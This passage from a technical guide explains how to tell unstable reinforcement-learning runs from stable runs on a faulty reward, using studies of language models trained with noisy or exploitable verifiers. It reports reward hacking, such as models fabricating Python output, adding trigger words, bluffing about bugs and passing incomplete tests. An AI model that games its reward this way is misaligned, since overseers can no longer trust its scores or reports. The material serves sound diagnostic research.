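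The agent's state becomes the environment state paired with the stage. This pair has the Markov property if the environment is Markov and the reward depends on the past only through the stage. A café with 100 positions and ten stages needs 1,000 states, far fewer than would be needed with a history window long enough to contain nine earlier purchases.

The rules also let the agent reuse its experience. After one purchase, it can work out the reward and next stage it would have had from each of the ten stages, and make ten Q-learning updates from that single step. This is possible because Q-learning is off-policy and the stage does not affect how the agent moves around the café.

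However, the designer has to know the stages and needs a reliable detector for the events. If the detector misses 2% of purchases, the count has only a 0.98⁹ ≈ 83% chance of being right after nine purchases, and a wrong count persists until something resets it. A finite automaton also suits clear stages better than gradual change. To track a rater's tiredness, the designer would have to divide it into levels and guess when the rater moves between them.

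### Testing for lost history

Chandak and colleagues use their criterion to design the agent's memory, but it also suggests a way to test whether a state leaves something out. The test is to check whether past observations improve the prediction of the reward once the present state and action are known.

The designer collects episodes with a fixed policy and a fixed reward model, and trains two predictors of the reward, one using only the present state and action and the other also using the last few observations, actions and rewards. She compares their errors on held-out episodes. As a control, she can shuffle the histories among records with the same or similar states and actions. Any advantage of the second predictor that remains after shuffling doesn't come from the history.

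The improvement in prediction may look small even when history determines which action is best. Suppose the agent chooses between long and short answers at random. Without history, the best prediction for a long answer is 0.65, with a mean squared error of 0.65 × 0.35 = 0.228. If the last action is known, the predictions are 0.8 and 0.5, and the error is (0.16 + 0.25)/2 = 0.205, only 10% lower. With 100 long answers after each type of previous answer, the difference of 0.3 between the two averages has a standard error of about 0.06, so a few hundred answers are enough to detect it.

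The policy has to produce varied histories. An agent that writes short answers 90% of the time writes two long ones in a row on about 1% of steps, so 1,000 steps contain only about ten examples of the case that matters.

When γ is above 0, the designer should run the same comparison for the next state, because earlier events may affect where the agent ends up without changing the immediate reward. She should also rule out two other causes of a positive result. If the reward model changed during data collection, past rewards would help predict new ones because they show which version was in use. If the first predictor is too small or poorly trained, the history may only be supplying information already in the present state.

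As a second check, the designer can collect data with two policies that both try every action, train a fresh Q-function on each dataset until it settles, and compare the estimates for the same states and actions. If the task is Markov, tabular Q-functions trained on enough data will have the same values. In the rater example, the estimated value of a long answer would be near 0.8 with data from an agent that mostly writes short answers and near 0.5 with data from one that mostly writes long ones. With neural networks, the estimates can also differ because each network fits best where it has the most data, so the designer should compare only situations that are common in both datasets.

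## Telling an unstable run from a stable run on the wrong reward

The history test checks for one fault, but a designer rarely knows which fault to test for when a run goes wrong. A falling score can come from unstable learning or from stable learning on a bad reward. Language models trained by policy gradient provide evidence on how to tell the two apart. Their training normally uses neither a long-lived replay memory nor a target network, so stale labels and runaway bootstrapping are unlikely to cause a failure.

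### A verifier with planted errors

Egashira, Vero and colleagues at ETH Zurich ran a controlled experiment of this kind in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (May 2026). They trained two language models, Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B, on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. A program can check these answers exactly, so the researchers could plant errors in the verifier and still measure true accuracy throughout training. Training ran for 500 steps, and at each step the model answered 64 new questions four times each.

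They used a variant of GRPO, which compares each answer with the model's other answers to the same question. If answer i gets reward rᵢ, its advantage is:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − group mean) / (group standard deviation)

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more probable. If four answers to a question get rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0, the accepted answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each of the others has −0.58. If all four rewards are equal, every advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing from that question.

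Some of the planted errors were random and others were systematic. The table shows the percentage of 500 new questions that the trained models answered correctly on the first try:

| Verifier | Qwen | OLMo |
| --- | --- | --- |
| (before training) | 20.6 | 16.2 |
| No errors | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| Rejects a random 50% of correct answers | 84.1 | 80.0 |
| Accepts a random 50% of wrong answers | 82.2 | 87.4 |
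| Rejects correct answers in a common format | 85.2 | 93.0 |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right number | 69.2 | 54.3 |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3 | 54.3 |
| Accepts any answer containing "python" | 0.6 | 2.0 |

Egashira and colleagues call the outcome a delay if true accuracy rises more slowly than with a perfect verifier but ends at a similar level. Random errors and systematic false negatives both caused delays. When the verifier systematically rejected correct answers in a particular format, the models stopped using that format, and the verdicts were then mostly correct. In an extreme test, the verifier rejected every answer in English, and Qwen learned to answer in Chinese. For OLMo, "delay" is partly a forecast, because the run with half of its correct answers rejected was still 13.5 points behind the perfect-verifier run after 500 steps.

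In a plateau, true accuracy rises but levels off too low. When the verifier accepted near misses, its false-positive rate was almost 100% by about step 50. Nearly every answer then earned a reward of 1, so the advantages were 0 and learning stalled.

In a collapse, true accuracy falls. The models trained with the "python" error learned to write Python code and make up its output. The same three outcomes appeared with three random seeds and with a 32-billion-parameter model.

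### Why the initial error rate did not predict the outcome

The "Certainly" and "python" rules each accept any answer that contains the word, but they led to different outcomes because the two words are associated with different behaviour. A model that starts with "Certainly" can still do the sum properly, whereas one that writes code it cannot run has to guess the result.

Egashira and colleagues measure this with the conditional advantage of a trigger t, which is the average advantage, computed from the true rewards, of the answers that contain t. If two of four answers are correct, the true advantages are 1, 1, −1 and −1. A phrase that appears in one correct answer and both wrong ones then has a conditional advantage of (1 − 1 − 1)/3 = −0.33.

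They tested about 60 three-word-piece phrases as triggers, with one training run each. Four of the OLMo runs show the pattern:

| Phrase that the verifier accepts | Initial frequency | Conditional advantage | Final true reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "to the result" | 12.1% | 0.27 | 0.68 |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | 0.21 | 0.72 |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 0.89 |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 0.02 |

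Phrases associated with correct answers led to plateaus, while those associated with wrong answers led to collapse if they were common at the start but did little harm if they were rare. With four answers per question, a phrase that occurs in 5.9% of answers appears in about 22% of groups, and one that occurs in 12.8% appears in about 42%. In groups without the phrase, training favours whatever distinguishes correct answers from wrong ones, which probably eliminates a rare phrase associated with wrong answers.

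A verifier with a lower initial error rate can produce a less accurate model. When the verifier accepted near misses on only one side of the right answer, it initially accepted fewer wrong answers than when it accepted them on both sides. But the models ended up less accurate, probably because the one-sided reward pushed them to overestimate or underestimate.

The outcome also depends on the model. An instruction-tuned version of Qwen never wrote the word "python", so it learned as if the verifier had no errors. But it collapsed at most of the near-miss thresholds, where the original models had only plateaued.

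A designer can estimate conditional advantage before training by auditing a sample of the initial policy's outputs, but has to know or guess the trigger. The measure has been tested only on this arithmetic task.

*Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) shows that two reward schemes with the same average reward at the start can lead to opposite behaviour. In its code task, a model says whether a program has a bug. The model receives a reward of b for calling the program correct, a claim nobody checks, or r for giving an input that makes the program fail. If the model's input makes a buggy program fail with probability p, honestly reporting the bug has the higher expected reward when pr > b.

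One experiment compared a real checker with a lottery that rewarded honest answers at random, with a fixed probability equal to the initial p. In a logic task with the same structure, where the expected reward for honesty started at 95% of the reward for bluffing (pr/b = 0.95), all four lottery runs collapsed into bluffing. All four checker runs also moved towards bluffing at first, but recovered to between 68% and 85% honesty. Under the checker, the model's honest attempts improved, which raised p and moved pr above b before bluffs had replaced the honest attempts.

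### When noisy rewards are harmless

Some studies of language models conclude that a faulty verifier is good enough, while others find that faulty rewards are destructive. Gupta and Joshi surveyed 58 studies in *Checking the Checkers* (October 2026) and concluded that most of the apparent contradictions disappear after accounting for the type of error and the training setup.

When errors are random, the sign of the error index J (1 minus the sum of the two error rates) again determines the direction of learning. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) shows that under GRPO, the average advantage of correct answers exceeds that of wrong ones by J/σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the observed rewards.

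Rad and colleagues tested this on Python programming problems by flipping verdicts at random over 1,410 training steps. The model solved about 12.8% of new problems before training. Its accuracy afterwards, averaged over five runs, was:

| J | False-positive rate | False-negative rate | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
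| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |

At the same J, false positives did more damage than false negatives, and the formula suggests this is because they make the gap J/σ smaller. At the initial accuracy, σ is 0.19 with only the false negatives and 0.44 with only the false positives, so the gap is 2.3 times larger with false negatives. The theory predicts that every run with a positive J eventually reaches the same accuracy, but the runs were too short to confirm this.

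The difference between random and systematic errors explains much of the disagreement. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, randomly flipping the rewards for 40% of questions (J = 0.2) lowered final accuracy on a mathematics test only from 75.9% to 72.0%. Another study introduced systematic errors by replacing correct reference answers with the model's own wrong answers, which rewarded mistakes the model already tended to make. Accuracy fell by 1.5 points when 10% of the reference answers were wrong and by 9.8 points when all of them were.

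Systematic errors that the policy cannot exploit often do little harm. In one study, incomplete software tests raised the training reward by 8.4 points but changed held-out accuracy by only 0.2. By contrast, several policies trained against automated judges learned to produce answers with almost no content, which the judges accepted.

The J analysis does not explain every result. One Llama model collapsed when 30% of the rewards were flipped, although J was still 0.4. Purely random rewards raised a Qwen model's score on a mathematics test by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. The cause is disputed, but one explanation is that the test problems were in the model's training data. Of the 46 surveyed studies that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model, so a control run with random rewards is a useful check on any claimed improvement.

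### Ratio clipping and KL penalties

A third group of results in the survey comes from a study in which random errors lowered scores by 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending on the model. The study used a fixed training budget and a KL penalty, but no ratio clipping.

Ratio clipping limits how much the policy can gain from one batch of answers. PPO and GRPO often make several updates on the same batch. Let w be the probability of an answer, or a word-piece in it, under the current policy divided by its probability when the model generated it. With a clipping width ε, the objective is:

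min( wA, clip(w, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)A )

If the clipping range ε is 0.2 and an answer with a positive advantage had a probability of 1%, raising its probability above 1.2% no longer increases the objective. A wrong reward can therefore have only a limited effect per batch. Random errors tend to average out across batches, while a systematic error pushes the policy in the same direction every time.

Rad and colleagues find that clipping hardly changes the average direction of learning when updates are small. In the study that reported large losses, restoring clipping raised accuracy under noise by about 6 points, so training without clipping may have caused some of the damage.

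A KL penalty discourages the policy from moving away from a reference policy π₀, usually the initial model. Wang and colleagues, in their survey of reward hacking, give the usual objective, which can be written as:

E[ r̂ ] − λ KL(π ‖ π₀), with KL(π ‖ π₀) = E[ log( π(y) / π₀(y) ) ]

The averages are over answers y from the current policy, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. For a reward of 0 or 1 with random errors, the policy that maximises this objective satisfies:

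odds of a correct answer = initial odds × exp(J/λ)

If the initial accuracy is 20% and λ is 0.2, the final accuracy is 97% for J = 1, 75% for J = 0.5 and 40% for J = 0.2. More training does not raise the lower figures, because the penalty balances the weaker reward signal. GRPO's division by the standard deviation changes these numbers, but Rad and colleagues prove that the final accuracy under GRPO also depends on J. Random errors that would only delay an unpenalised run can therefore lower the final accuracy of a penalised one.

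### A collapse with correct verdicts

A language model can collapse even if the verifier correctly marks every answer. In *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-1.7B on mathematics problems with an added reward for brevity. In several runs they also applied a length-based term to wrong answers. All of these runs collapsed, including one with a weight of only 0.01, in which test accuracy fell from 88.8% to 65.8% and average output shrank from 5,553 to 901 tokens.

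Lee and colleagues blame GRPO's normalisation. If two wrong answers have rewards of −0.002 and −0.004 because they differ slightly in length, normalisation gives them advantages of 1 and −1, the same as if one had been right and the other wrong.

The evidence for the collapse is stronger than the evidence for this explanation. The reward formula printed for the test runs gives longer wrong answers a higher reward, but the derivation assumes they get a lower one. One of the two runs with no length term on wrong answers also collapsed. A designer who sees a collapse should therefore test the extra reward terms and the normalisation before blaming the verifier.

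### How true reward rises and falls

With reward models, the usual sign of trouble is a true reward that first rises and then falls. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this by using a large reward model as the true reward and training smaller proxies on its judgements. They defined the distance from the starting policy as d = √KL(π ‖ π₀). The change in true reward approximately followed:

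- Best-of-n sampling: R = d(α − βd)
- Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β depend on the reward model. For reinforcement learning, the formula peaks at log d = α/β − 1. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.4, the true reward peaks at d = 4.5 (a KL divergence of 20), 1.8 above its starting value. By d = 12.2, it has fallen back to its starting value, while the proxy score has kept rising.

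Gao and colleagues show that random noise can't explain the fall in true reward. If the proxy were the true reward plus independent, normally distributed noise, a higher proxy score would always mean a higher true reward on average. For example, if the noise and the true reward had equal variance, an output with a proxy score 2 above average would have an expected true reward 1 above average. The fall must therefore have another cause, such as errors that are systematically larger for unusual outputs.

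"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" reports that a KL penalty worked like early stopping in its experiments. The penalty kept the policy closer to its starting point but did not improve the true reward at a given KL distance. The paper cautions that this result may depend on the training settings. KL distance also can't be used to compare how much different training methods have optimised, since reinforcement learning moved the policy much further in KL than best-of-n sampling did for a similar amount of optimisation.

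*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same curve fits methods that train directly on preferences without a separate reward model. A quadratic curve in d fitted about as well, so the exact formula is less certain than the overall shape. Correcting for answer length did not prevent overoptimisation.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how much optimisation a given amount of preference data can support. For M comparisons and a KL budget of K, they found that the achievable gain grows roughly as:

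√( min(log M, K) )

The KL budget should therefore grow with the logarithm of the amount of data. If the budget is large enough, increasing the data from 1,000 comparisons to a million raises the achievable gain by a factor of only √2 ≈ 1.4.

The experiments used between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy, √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in peak true reward and log M explained 99.0%, so the two fit almost equally well. The experiments again used another reward model in place of human judgement, and they selected or reweighted existing answers without training a policy.

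### Four measurements on a live run

The designer should start with the cheapest measurement and work towards the most expensive.

Value estimates that keep rising past the largest possible correct value show that learning is unstable, but estimates below that ceiling may still be wrong. If no reward exceeds r_max in size, including bonuses and penalties, the ceiling is r_max/(1 − γ). Van Hasselt and colleagues used this limit to detect soft divergence in 2018. With γ = 1, as is common for language models, the ceiling is the largest total reward possible in one episode. It helps to plot the largest estimates as well as the average.

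The second check compares the average value estimate with the discounted proxy return that the policy collects from the same states, scored by the current reward model. If the gap grows steadily, the value estimates may be diverging. If it jumps at each reward-model update and then shrinks, they are lagging behind the reward model. An estimate that stays above the return by a steady amount suggests overestimation. The first two checks don't apply to a policy-gradient run without a value function.

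To compare the proxy with the true reward, someone has to judge a random sample of current outputs without seeing their proxy scores. More proxy rewards can't replace this audit because of the no-free-lunch theorem. If the proxy reward rises while the audited reward falls, the policy is exploiting the proxy, even if the training curves look smooth.

Suppose the auditor checks 200 accepted outputs and finds that 10% are wrong. The standard error is √(0.1 × 0.9/200) = 2.1 percentage points, so the 95% margin of error is about 4 points, giving a range of 6% to 14%. Halving the margin requires 800 outputs. If a second audit of 200 finds 15% wrong, the difference of 5 points has a margin of about 6.5 points, so it could be due to chance.

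These figures assume that the outputs are independent. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, a checker's failures on eight answers to the same question had a correlation of 0.53. At that correlation, 200 answers to 25 questions give about as much information as 42 independent ones, and the margin of error grows from 4 points to 9. It is better to audit one answer to each of 200 questions.

To estimate the verifier's error rates on current outputs, the designer has to audit both accepted and rejected outputs. The false-positive rate is the share of wrong outputs that the verifier accepts, not the share of accepted outputs that are wrong. Suppose the verifier accepts 600 of 1,000 outputs, and the audits suggest that 10% of the accepted ones are wrong and 5% of the rejected ones are correct. Then the verifier accepted 60 wrong outputs and rejected 380, so its false-positive rate is 60/440,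 or about 14%. It accepted 540 correct outputs and rejected 20, so its false-negative rate is 20/560, or about 4%.

If the verifier later accepts 950 outputs and the audits find the same two percentages, the false-positive rate is 95/142.5 = 67%. An auditor who looked only at accepted outputs would have noticed no change. Random errors keep both error rates constant, so a clear change shows that the errors depend on the outputs. Gupta and Joshi cite a verifier whose rejection rate for wrong answers fell from 68% to 17% as the model producing them became stronger. They recommend reporting error rates on the policy's own outputs at the start and end of training.

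### Changing one thing at a time

These measurements narrow down the possible causes, and controlled experiments can test those that remain. The designer starts several copies of the run from the same checkpoint, leaves one unchanged as a baseline, and changes one thing in each of the others. She uses at least three random seeds if the compute budget allows.

| Change | Likely cause if the problem goes away |
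| --- | --- |
| Freeze the reward model | Updates that come too fast, or a feedback loop with the policy |
| Relabel the whole memory | Stale labels |
| Use the true reward on a small task | Errors in the proxy |
| Add recent history to the state | An earlier event that the state left out |

The frozen copy has to run long enough for the values to catch up, which can take tens of thousands of steps.

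The small task should have a true reward that a program can calculate, like the sums in the ETH Zurich study. The designer trains the policy on it once with the proxy and once with the true reward. If both runs fail in the same way, she should look for a fault in the learning method. If only the proxy run fails, the proxy caused the failure. If neither fails, the task may be too simple for the policy to find the exploit.

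### Three invented runs

The following runs and all their numbers are invented.

**Divergence.** A warehouse robot uses Q-learning with a fixed reward between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, so its ceiling is 100.

| Steps | Average value estimate | Proxy return | Audited true return |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100,000 | 40 | 35 | 33 |
| 200,000 | 140 | 34 | 32 |
| 300,000 | 900 | 12 | 11 |

The value estimates rose above the highest possible return before the robot's behaviour got worse, and the proxy return stayed close to the true return. The values also diverged on a small task with the true reward, so a better reward would not have helped. The designer went back to the checkpoint at 100,000 steps and restored the target network, which she had removed to speed up learning.

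Value estimates can lag behind a change in the reward model. A cleaning robot has the same range of rewards, a memory of 100,000 transitions and a reward model that the designer replaces every 20,000 steps. Just after one replacement, the average value estimate is 50, but the return under the new model is 20. The audited true return is 19, so the new model is accurate. By the next replacement, the gap between the value estimate and the return under the model has shrunk only from 30 to 24.

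In a copy with relabelled memory, the gap shrinks to 11 in the same time. In another copy, the designer freezes the reward model without relabelling the memory. The gap there is also 24 after 20,000 steps, but it falls below 1 after 200,000, once new transitions have replaced the old ones and the values have adjusted. Stale labels therefore caused part of the delay, and bootstrapping caused the rest. She relabels the memory at every update and replaces the reward model less often.

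**Exploitation.** A language model writes short programs, and a verifier runs an incomplete set of tests. It never rejects a correct program.

| Step | Accepted | Wrong among accepted | Correct overall | False-positive rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 40% | 5% | 38% | 3% |
| 300 | 70% | 10% | 63% | 19% |
| 600 | 95% | 45% | 52% | 90% |

The training reward rises throughout, but true accuracy falls by 11 points between steps 300 and 600. The margin of error on that drop is about 7 points if each audit covers 200 accepted programs. On a small task with complete tests, accuracy keeps rising, so the learning method works. The designer stops the run, returns to step 300 and adds tests that catch the incorrect programs.

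### Repairs and early stopping

The right response depends on what the measurements and experiments found:

| Finding | What to do |
| --- | --- |
| Values above the ceiling | Return to an earlier checkpoint, then add a target network, longer returns or truncation |
| Gap that jumps at reward updates | Relabel the memory and let the values catch up before the next update |
| Steady overestimation that harms behaviour | Use a double estimator |
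| Constant error rates, with J well above 0 | Continue with more data, or correct for the errors |
| J at or below 0 | Stop and replace the verifier |
| Rising false-positive rate and falling true reward | Stop, return to the best audited checkpoint and repair the reward |
| Reward that depends on missing history | Add the history if it belongs to the task, or correct the measurement if it does not |

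In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) propose two ways to correct the training signal for random errors. One needs only the false-negative rate, which they estimate during training by rechecking some rejected answers. Gupta and Joshi point out that the correction has to come after GRPO's normalisation, which would otherwise cancel it. They also note that nobody has tested either correction against false positives that the policy can exploit.

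Occasional access to the true reward can help with such false positives. Egashira and colleagues alternated between the faulty verifier and a perfect one. When they used the perfect verifier once every ten steps, most runs that would have plateaued were only delayed, but they had to use it every second step to prevent the "python" collapse. The policy usually kept using the trigger but learned to combine it with correct answers. An ensemble of reward models can also help, unless its members share the error.

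Early stopping limits the damage when the designer can't repair the reward. She saves checkpoints, audits them at regular intervals and keeps the one with the highest true reward. She can't choose by proxy score, because it often keeps rising after the true reward peaks. If she trains again with the same reward model and method, the KL divergence at the earlier peak is a reasonable first guess for where to stop.

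When several checkpoints are audited, the highest measured accuracy is likely to be an overestimate, just as the maximum of several noisy value estimates is. If ten checkpoints all have a true accuracy of 90% and an auditor checks 200 outputs from each, the best result will be about 3 points too high on average. Auditing a new sample of outputs from the chosen checkpoint gives an estimate without this bias.

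True reward sometimes recovers after a fall. Some of Bottman and Oblomkov's code runs became almost completely dishonest before they recovered. If the verifier's error rates are steady and the policy is getting better at the honest behaviour, the designer can save the best checkpoint and keep training a copy for a limited time. If the false-positive rate is rising, further training is more likely to strengthen the exploit.
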